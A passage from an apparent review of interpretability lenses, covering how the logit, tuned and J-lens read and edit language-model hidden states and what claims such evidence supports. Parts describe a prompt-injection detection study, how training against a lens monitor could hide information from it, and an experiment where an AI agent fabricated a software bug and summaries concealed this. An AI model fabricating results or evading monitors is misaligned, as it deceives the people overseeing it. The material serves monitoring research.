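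Nadaf tested 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, with 10% accuracy as the cutoff for success for both the edit and the logit lens. The edit worked in 10 combinations where the lens couldn't recover the answer at any layer, and the reverse happened in only 3. A simplified tuned lens, which rescales each coordinate separately, made little difference. The edits had some advantage, because Nadaf kept the best result over all layers and strengths. Still, some vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave incoherent words when read through the unembedding. They probably specify which operation the later layers should perform rather than which word to output.

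### The 2024 benchmark

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared four interpretability methods as editing tools: the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and linear probes. A lens normally only converts hidden states into word scores, so they added a way to convert edited scores back into a hidden state:

1. Encode: compute the word scores z = W h, where W is the unembedding matrix. For the tuned lens, use W A, where A is the translator's matrix.
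2. Edit: set the chosen word's score to α times the highest score in z.
3. Decode: compute the new hidden state h_new = W⁺ z_new, and let the model continue from there.

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so usually no hidden state raises one token's score and leaves all the others unchanged. The pseudoinverse gives the state whose scores are closest to the edited ones, measured by total squared difference.

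For example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the vocabulary has three words, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "coffee", (0, 1) for "snow" and (1, 1) for "cocoa". Adding the vector for "coffee" raises the scores of "coffee" and "cocoa" by 1 each. If we instead raise the score of "coffee" by 1 and decode, the state moves by (0.67, −0.33). The score of "coffee" then rises by 0.67, "cocoa" rises by 0.33 and "snow" falls by 0.33. Decoding therefore partly corrects for the overlap between word vectors.

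Sparse autoencoders have their own decoder. For probes, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state. They also tested steering vectors, which are average differences between the hidden states of contrasting sentences.

The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Bhalla and colleagues tried to steer each one towards ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". They used two metrics:

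- *Intervention success rate* is the share of outputs that mention the topic, compared across methods at the same relative size of edit.
- The *coherence–intervention tradeoff* shows how text quality changes as the success rate rises. Another language model rated the quality, and its ratings correlated with those of human raters at between 0.71 and 0.94.

The two lenses generally did best. With edits that kept average coherence within one point of its normal level, the logit lens succeeded in about 50% of cases and the tuned lens in about 60%. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to reach reasonable success rates. The probes had classified their test sentences perfectly, so this is another case where accurate decoding did not give an effective direction for editing. Only ReFT-r1, a set of directions trained for steering with labeled data, rivaled the lenses,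 and it was available only for Gemma.

Bhalla and colleagues treat the success rate as a measure of causal fidelity. That seems too generous, because an output counts as a success if it contains the topic word, and the lens edits work by raising that word's score. When the edits were too strong, every method produced repetitive text, but only the lenses repeated the topic itself, as in a long string of "Yoga". We would expect this if the edit reached the output directly. The sparse autoencoders' edit directions were nearly perpendicular to the lenses' directions, even where both methods succeeded, so success doesn't establish that any one direction is the one the model uses.

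Prompting the model to talk about the topic did better than every internal edit, keeping the text more coherent at a given success rate. The researchers couldn't test this on GPT-2 small, which isn't trained to follow instructions. Prompting also generally did better on three harder targets, religious speech, gendered language and French. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on Gemma 2 with the same outcome. This is a good reason to prefer prompts for controlling a model, but it has little bearing on whether a lens is faithful, because a prompt doesn't test any particular direction.

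The benchmark predates the Jacobian lens by more than a year and a half, and its models are small by current standards. It also tested only edits that make a topic more present in the output. Later experiments change something the model needs in order to work out an answer.

### Pushing a word and swapping an entity

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared both kinds of edit on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. In one task, the prompt gives five countries with their capitals and then "France", and the model answers "Paris". An experimenter can get "Tokyo" instead either by pushing the hidden state at the last token towards "Tokyo", or by replacing "France" with "Japan" at the "France" token and leaving the model to find the capital.

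With d for a word's unit vector under either lens, the push is

h_new = h + α ‖h‖ d

and the swap is

h_new = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

The swap removes the old word's component and adds s times that amount along the new word's vector. Anthropic's coordinate swap instead exchanges the amounts along the two words' vectors. In the main experiment, α was 1 and s was 2, and each edit changed one token position at one layer.

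| Test | Logit lens | J-lens | Copying the whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push: first layer at which at least 90% succeed | 6–8, depending on the task | 22–30 | – |
| Swap: country, to change the capital | 2% | 73% | 99% |
| Swap: product, to change the company | 16% | 45% | 95% |
| Swap: word, to change its antonym or French translation | At most 7% | At most 1% | 80–88% |

The last column shows the results of replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the new word, which gives a practical upper limit for a swap. Random edits of the same size as the J-lens swaps succeeded at most 1% of the time. The logit lens's figures for countries and products come from the layers where the J-lens worked best. At its own best layer, the logit lens still reached only 6% for countries.

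The two edits give opposite rankings because they test different things. A push tests whether a vector can set the output at the position where we add it. The logit lens's vector for "Tokyo" is the vector the unembedding uses to score "Tokyo", so it can raise that score without any processing by the later layers. The push is also as large as the hidden state. Its success from layer 7 shows that the residual stream preserves what we add, but is little evidence of how the model normally finds a capital.

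A swap works only if later layers use the new vector to look up the answer, as in Anthropic's experiments. The swap also changes the hidden state by only 1 to 5% of its length. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, which suggests that the swap was too weak or misdirected rather than generally disruptive.

The two lenses give very different vectors for the same word through most of the model. Their average cosine similarity is 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Zahedi and colleagues describe the J-lens vector as a direction that later layers usually turn into the word, and the logit-lens vector as the word in its final form. The model has little left to compute at the last token, so pushing along the J-lens vector there works only near the top of the model, where the two vectors are similar.

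J-lens vectors can still work for pushing. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports pushes at about half depth in 19 language models, at every position from the 16th onwards. In 18 of the models, 92 to 100% of the pushed words ranked first among 1,500 candidates. The J-lens averages over effects on later positions, so it makes sense that its vectors work better when the edit covers many positions.

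The same experiment measured the changes in all the other candidate words. The overlap between J-lens vectors predicted these changes with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled. Predicting them is a harder test than making one word rank first. But related words often have similar vectors, so a push towards "cat" might raise "dog" even if the push took the direct route to the output.

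A swap deletes one concept and adds another, and either step might be responsible for its success. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests the steps separately in five models, using vectors derived for concepts that may span several tokens. Replacing the old concept gave more clean swaps than only deleting it or only adding the new one. Across the models, the J-lens version produced the new concept's answer in 28 to 60% of trials, while adding random vectors of matched size did so in fewer than 5%.

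### Reading a word before editing it

J-lens swaps failed on antonyms and translations even though copying the whole hidden state usually worked. So the hidden state must have contained what the model needed, but the J-lens had a poor direction for it. In the early layers, the J-lens ranks a country first or second at the country's own token, but at layer 4 it ranks the antonym and translation words only about 200th.

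Zahedi and colleagues therefore propose that, before swapping a word, researchers read the hidden state at that word's own token with the J-lens and use the J-lens vector only if the word appears in the readout. Across 100 pairs, the worse the J-lens ranked the old word, the less the swap resembled the change made by copying the hidden state (rank correlation −0.62).

Words with more senses in the dictionary database WordNet tended to rank worse. "Flat", for example, has 24 senses, while "decorative" has one. The researchers attribute the lower ranking to the averaging in the Jacobian, since the effects of a word with many senses vary until the model identifies which sense applies, at around layer 16.

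The edit also has to be made before about layer 21 or 22. By then, the information that later tokens need from the entity's token has already been copied to them, so changing the entity's token has no effect. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the *handoff*. Only one of 100 pairs succeeded. Replacing "undue" with "rural" changed the antonym from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20 and at double the usual strength. "Comfortable" didn't enter the J-lens's top five until layer 23, which was too late for the swap to work.

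### Readable at two tokens

A word can pass this check and still not respond to a swap. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. "Texas" is readable at the "Dallas" token from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23.

Swapping the state with the J-lens at the city's token made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of pairs. Swapping the country in similar questions about world cities worked in 98%. Logit lens swaps worked in 38% and 25% of pairs, respectively, and random edits never worked. At the last token, however, J-lens swaps worked in at most 8% of US pairs and 22% of world pairs. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model uses the state at the city's token and not at the last one.

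The evidence at the city's token is strong, since the swap worked about as often as copying the whole hidden state. The failure at the last token is harder to interpret. On the Dallas question, the swap there made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The J-lens and logit-lens vectors have begun to converge at that depth, so the swap may have worked partly by raising the score for "California" directly, which would hide a smaller rise in "Sacramento". Reporting the score for "Sacramento" would show whether this happened.

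The results come from one model and one prompt format per task, and include only questions the model answered correctly. A small test on Gemma 3 1B showed the same pattern. Country swaps succeeded 90% of the time with the J-lens and 23% of the time with the logit lens.

### Erasing a false premise in Minerva-7B

Experimenters can also edit the model by erasing a word's vector. Davide and Collovà (*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, 2026) tried this on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They asked it questions containing a false claim, such as how many people live in "London, capital of France". The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of 125 prompts. In 25 of these, the J-lens still ranked the true word among its top ten in the later layers.

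For those 25 prompts, they removed the component along the false word's J-lens vector at every position in layers 19 to 29 (of 32), then had the model answer again. Two people judged the main edit and the random control without knowing which was which.

| Direction erased | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vector of the false word | 22 | 11 |
| J-lens vector of the true word | 12 | 0 |
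| Random direction | 7 | 0 |
| J-lens vector of an unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| Direction from a linear truth probe | 3 | 0 |

The gap between 11 corrections and none for the random direction is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The control with the true word is less informative than it looks, because erasing "Paris" makes it harder for the model to output "Paris" and so could hardly have corrected the answer. It does show that an edit can change many answers without correcting them. A better control would erase another prominent word from the same prompt.

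Davide and Collovà also repeated the main edit with the logit lens's vectors, which are plain unembedding vectors, and it worked about as well. These restored the true word in 12 cases and the J-lens's vectors in 13, according to an automatic check that is less reliable than the human judgments. They conclude that the J-lens helps to detect the suppressed truth but isn't needed to remove the falsehood. The edit may only stop the model from writing "London", so that it falls back on "Paris", which would make the result closer to a push in reverse than to a swap.

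The probe's failure is also ambiguous. It was 77% accurate at layer 10, but only about 61% accurate in the layers where the researchers erased its direction. Also, the probe detects whether a premise is false, and removing that signal would not necessarily give the model the correct name.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Eighteen of the 25 prompts phrase the falsehood the same way, and the edit made three answers worse. They also fitted their J-lens on 100 text samples, while Anthropic used 1,000.

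### Whether older lenses are useful for editing

Every lens with a linear map assigns each word a vector that an experimenter can add, remove or swap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends J-lens vectors for steering, but its statement that "interventional utility is largely absent" from the logit lens and the tuned lens is wrong as a general claim. In the 2024 benchmark, these two older lenses were among the best tools for making a model mention a word. The logit lens's vectors also worked much earlier than the J-lens's for single-token pushes in Gemma, and the two lenses' vectors worked equally well for erasing false words in Minerva.

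The claim is much closer to the truth for intermediate concepts. Swaps with the logit lens rarely worked in Gemma's fact lookup, although their 38% success rate on the US city questions was far above the random control. There is less evidence about the tuned lens, because neither the Gemma nor the Minerva experiments included it. The evidence that its swaps work poorly comes mainly from Anthropic's comparison on Claude models, which outside researchers can't repeat because they have no access to the hidden states.

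## What a match or a mismatch allows one to claim

Whether a mismatch between a lens and a model matters depends on the claim. A lens that reads a copy of some information that the model doesn't use can still detect that information reliably, but it is a poor guide to which edit would change the model's answer.

### Four mismatches

| Mismatch | Claims that fall | Claims that stand |
|---|---|---|
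| The lens uses a direction that the model ignores | The model bases its answer on this direction, so editing it will change the answer | The information is in the hidden state, and the readout predicts the output on similar texts |
| The model uses a direction that the lens misses | A concept that is missing from the readout plays no part in the answer | Whatever experiments have shown about the directions the lens does read |
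| Both use the direction, but with different effects | The lens's output shows which way an edit will move the model | The direction matters to the model |
| Both use the direction, but the model does so only in some tasks | The model uses this concept in general | The model uses it in the tasks tested |

An unused direction does little harm if the lens only has to detect something. The truth probe on Gemma relied partly on such directions and still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. A missed direction is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rule something out. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* examined five families of factual concepts at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A nonlinear probe recovered all five with a score above 0.7, while a measure of how accessible they were to a linear readout was zero. The information was there, but a linear lens would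 probably have shown nothing. (Steering had no effect at that layer either, so this doesn't show that the model uses the concepts in that form.)

The other two mismatches arise because the effect of a direction varies with the context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* writes the effect of a small push as a product of three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

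- *Capacity* is how much the push spreads the model's logits apart.
- *Responsiveness* is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the words that express the concept.
- *Alignment* is the correlation between the logit changes and membership in that set of words.

If capacity and alignment are the same in two contexts, but the concept's words have 50% of the probability in the first and 0.01% in the second, responsiveness is 0.5 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The same push therefore has 50 times the effect where the concept was already likely. Across four model families and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Where alignment was low, pushing along a concept's own direction could make the model less likely to express the concept.

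### One readout, four tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a clear case of a direction that the model uses in some tasks only. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language is obvious but never named. They then set four kinds of task:

- name the language
- answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it
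- continue the passage
- say whether the passage switches language partway through

Researchers used the J-lens to swap the name of a passage's language for another across the tokens of the question. In one example, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage. The model then reported that the passage was in French. Its answer for a famous author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

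Across eight passages, the reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, so one could not tell from the readout alone which answers depended on it.

The edit changed only the question's tokens, so the model could still pick up the language from the passage through attention. The unchanged continuations therefore show only that the model didn't need the lens vector at those tokens, and it may still use the same vector elsewhere. Access to the passage alone doesn't explain the difference between the tasks, because the model had the same access when it answered "French".

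### A count that appears only on request

Gurnee and colleagues ran a related experiment on eleven passages broken into lines of a certain width. To continue such a passage, the model has to track the length of the current line, and it broke its lines at about the right column. Yet in the example they show, no numbers appeared in the readout anywhere in the prompt. When they asked the model for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never output a number.

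The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, at all positions. The reported length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were.

The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem. If neither lens vector is present in the hidden state, swapping their coordinates changes almost nothing, and so could hardly have moved the line breaks whatever the model relies on. The numbers missing from the readout are more informative. The model evidently tracks line length in directions that the J-lens misses, so it would be wrong to conclude from the readout that it wasn't tracking length.

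A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Even the heaviest version had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a text is positive or negative. But accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, and performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

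Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic", and suggest that the word could be defined as not needing the lens's directions. Under that definition, it would be circular to say that a task was unaffected because it was automatic. They also acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need these directions. Anyone who claims that a model uses what the J-lens displays should therefore specify the task.

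### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims with a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates three kinds of question:

- *Association*: does A correlate with B?
- *Intervention*: does changing A change B?
- *Counterfactual*: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. If a probe can predict from a hidden state whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If an edit at that layer then changes how often the model refuses, the edit affects refusal on the prompts tested. The model may still have other mechanisms of refusal, and the edit may not work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

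Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims very hard to verify, but such claims seem easier to test in a neural network than in most sciences. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one value changed, while a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same time. The hard part is knowing that the edit changed only the intended concept.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The researchers describe these as potential gaps, and the count depends heavily on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

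Applied to five common claims about lenses, the hierarchy gives the following:

| Claim | Kind of question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The information is present" | Association | Accuracy on new data, with a check on what the lens itself has learned |
| "The model predicts X at this layer" | Association, or intervention if it means that later layers aren't needed | Accuracy on new data, or a run with later layers disabled |
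| "The model's belief changes across layers" | Association and intervention | An unbiased lens, and edits at each layer that move the output as the lens predicts |
| "This concept causes the answer" | Intervention, or counterfactual for a single prompt | Swaps or erasures, with controls |
| "This monitor will keep working after the model changes" | Whether a result transfers to a different model | A new test on the changed model |

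### "The information is present"

An accurate lens can support this claim even if it relies entirely on directions the model doesn't use. But the claim can be wrong if a probe's labels measure something other than what the researcher intended.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) had models solve problems in written steps, inserted an error into one step, and made the models continue from there. The models could ignore the error, correct it openly, or carry it through to a wrong answer. A probe on Gemma 2 9B predicted the outcome with 99.9% accuracy when the labels were based mostly on simple keyword rules. When a language model relabeled the cases, the same kind of probe on the same hidden states scored 75.0%. Always guessing the most common outcome would have scored about 67%.

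The old labels partly reflected which type of error the researchers inserted, so the probe could do well by using information about the error type rather than about what it was meant to detect. A tuned lens largely avoids this problem because it trains on the model's own output.

### "The model predicts X at this layer"

A model makes one prediction at each position, after its last layer. To get a prediction "at layer 20", a lens therefore replaces the rest of the model with something simpler. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the OCA lens each use a different replacement, so if their predictions differ, a claim based on one of them is partly about its replacement.

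Belrose and colleagues reproduced a result from Halawi and colleagues, using prompts that contained worked examples with wrong answers. On BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the tuned lens's predictions peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. This supports the claim that a simple map can get better answers from the early hidden states than the model finally gives, but it doesn't establish that the model itself first predicted the right answer and then let the bad examples override it.

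The layer at which a lens settles on an answer can give some indication of how difficult a question is for the model, whether or not the model itself predicts anything at that layer. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the lens's top prediction for a question stopped changing, and compared it with how long the model had taken to settle on its answer to the same question during training. The two correlated positively on all 11 tasks they report, and the tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight.

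### "The model's belief changes across layers"

Belrose and colleagues warn against treating the logit lens's changing output as a belief that responds to evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not change in a predictable direction, because anyone who could predict the change could profit by betting on it. Suppose the logit lens at some layer gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while the final layer gives it 4%, and "the" is in fact the next word 4% of the time. If the lens set the price of a ticket that pays a dollar when the next word is "the", the ticket would cost one cent on average and pay four, so a bettor who kept buying would make an average of three cents per ticket.

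The tuned lens has far less of this bias, but an unbiased output isn't necessarily a belief, since a lens that ignored the text and always returned the average distribution would also have no bias. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens's readouts are noisy and hard to interpret. So if a lens's output changes between an early layer and a middle one, the reason may only be that the lens doesn't work well at the early layer.

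To support a claim about belief, a researcher would also have to show that the model's answer depends on the hidden state in the way the lens predicts. The lens would have to pass this stimulus-response test at both layers. Without that test, it is safer to say that the lens's prediction changed.

### "This concept causes the answer"

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal standard for this claim. A researcher first writes a simple causal model in human terms. In the model for the question about the animal that spins webs, the clue determines the animal, and the animal determines the number of legs. The researcher then specifies which part of the network represents "animal". The simple model is faithful if changing that part of the network has the same result as changing the animal in the simple model.

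Networks rarely agree with a simple model on every intervention, so the share on which they agree measures how good the description is. Swapping intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 70% of two-step questions. By this standard, the simple account describes that 70% well and fails on the rest. The comparison is only approximate, because the formal test takes the new value from another prompt, while the swap builds it from lens vectors.

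A successful swap shows that changing the concept is enough to change the answer, but the model might also have other routes to that answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that this is evidence for *a* mechanism, but not for *the* mechanism. Testing whether a direction is necessary for the answer takes a different experiment, such as erasing it, and the two experiments can give different results.

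In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes-or-no questions about invented worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported on at least 96.9% of 80 questions, but the models themselves gave that answer on only 35 to 52.5%.

On Qwen2.5 7B, Ding and Zhang built a direction from the differences between paired questions with opposite answers. Erasing it removed 96% of the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the two questions in a pair, while erasing a random direction had no detectable effect. But moving the hidden state along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

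The 96% is less striking than it looks because the direction comes from differences between paired hidden states. Erasing it makes the two states more alike, which tends to make the outputs more alike too. A method that erases all linearly readable information about the answer removed only 22%, so the direction probably carries other differences between the questions. Ding and Zhang also copied the whole hidden state from a similar question that agreed with common sense, at layer 27 of a 28-layer model. This corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but at that layer the copied state probably already contained much of the other question's answer.

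The experiment supports the claim that the model's outputs for paired questions differ largely because of this direction, but not that the direction alone sets the answer.

### Readable directions that don't steer

Jia and Mu also tried to change the model's behavior by pushing along their probe's direction at layer 21 of Gemma's 42 layers. Across 11,556 generated continuations, this worked no better than pushing along random directions. For example, among 726 continuations in which the model had ignored the inserted error, none changed type.

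Combining eight of the probe's directions worked slightly better. At the strongest setting, it changed 14 (about 25%) of the 57 cases in which the model had carried the error through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 37%.

This result undermines the claim that the probe's direction can control the behavior, at least with edits of this kind. The model may still use the information. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at a single layer had a measurable effect there, but it faded within a few layers, while the effect of steering at a range of layers lasted to the output. The paper attributes the fading to "self-repair", in which later layers undo the edit. Self-repair may also have occurred in Jia and Mu's experiment.

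### When a correlation is enough

Many uses of a lens need no causal claim. A barometer helps predict storms without causing them, and a monitor for suspicious prompts only has to score bad prompts higher than good ones. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position, put forward by Neel Nanda and others in 2025, that judges interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen tasks. On this view, if a lens catches attacks, it matters little whether the model uses the same directions.

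An experiment with the tuned lens tests this argument. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a *prompt injection*, text meant to override the model's instructions. The injected sentence told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At every layer, they recorded the lens's log probability for each possible answer. They trained two standard outlier detectors on the records from normal prompts only, then tested them on records from a mix of normal and injected prompts.

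The score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked prompt above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the better of the two detectors for each lens. The baseline uses no lens and measures how far the middle layer's hidden state lies from those of normal prompts.

| Questions | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance baseline |
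|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 | 1.00 on each | 0.78–1.00 | 1.00 on each |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens detected the attack almost perfectly on five sets of questions without anyone having to establish which directions the model uses, which supports the pragmatic view. But the baseline did as well or better on eight of the nine sets, so the results give little reason to use a lens for this task. On MC TACO, the attack cut the model's score from 0.40 to 0.06, yet the tuned lens's detection score was only 0.74.

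The attack also followed a single template, so a detector could succeed by detecting an unusual extra sentence. Adding a harmless sentence in the same place would show whether the detector responds to the attack or to the extra text.

### Where correlation fails

A correlational monitor depends on conditions staying similar to those in its training data. In the earlier example of two numbers, a and b, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the model outputs b, while the lens sees only a and learns to predict 0.8a. Its average squared error is 0.36, compared with 1 for a lens that always predicts the average.

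If the monitor runs on a new kind of text in which a and b are unrelated, its error rises to 1.64, which is worse than having no lens, even though neither the lens nor the model has changed. A lens that read b directly would have no error on either kind of text. Joshi and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed under such a shift, and argue that success on a test task predicts success elsewhere only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the test task alone.

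Training a model against its monitor is a more direct threat. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever a lens displays a certain word. If the lens reads a copy of the information that the model doesn't use, training can remove that copy, and the lens will stop displaying the word while the model behaves as before. If the lens reads a direction that the model uses, removing it will also disrupt the behavior, unless the model learns to carry the information some other way. A causal match therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for training to defeat the monitor. The line-break experiment shows that even without such training, a model can use information in a form that a lens doesn't display.

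### "This monitor will keep working after the model changes"

A lens may lose little accuracy when its model undergoes ordinary further training. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a version of that model trained further to hold conversations, keeping the translators but using Vicuna's unembedding. On a set of conversations, the transferred lens predicted Vicuna's output about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. On more general text, its KL divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. These results cover only prediction, so the causal tests would need to be repeated on Vicuna.

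Good prediction after a change doesn't guarantee that edits will still work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* transferred directions from one language model to another using fitted maps. Probes kept most of their accuracy, while steering directions kept less of their effect in most pairs of models. The maps may have caused part of that loss.

Training can also change what a lens displays without targeting the lens. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. They then had it summarize, without interruptions, an AI agent's progress in 27 records where the agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. Another model scored the summaries from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real). Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as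 "honestly" and "truth" also appeared more often in the J-lens readout before the model wrote anything.

Erasing 176 lens vectors for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. Here, the new words in the readout corresponded to something the model used. The effect was less specific to the trained model on a second test, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim. Erasing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

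Other training could have the opposite effect. Gurnee and colleagues warn that if training reinforces a harmful behavior often enough, the behavior might become automatic and no longer pass through the directions that the lens reads. They recommend the J-lens as one of several monitoring tools and don't claim that it is sufficient.
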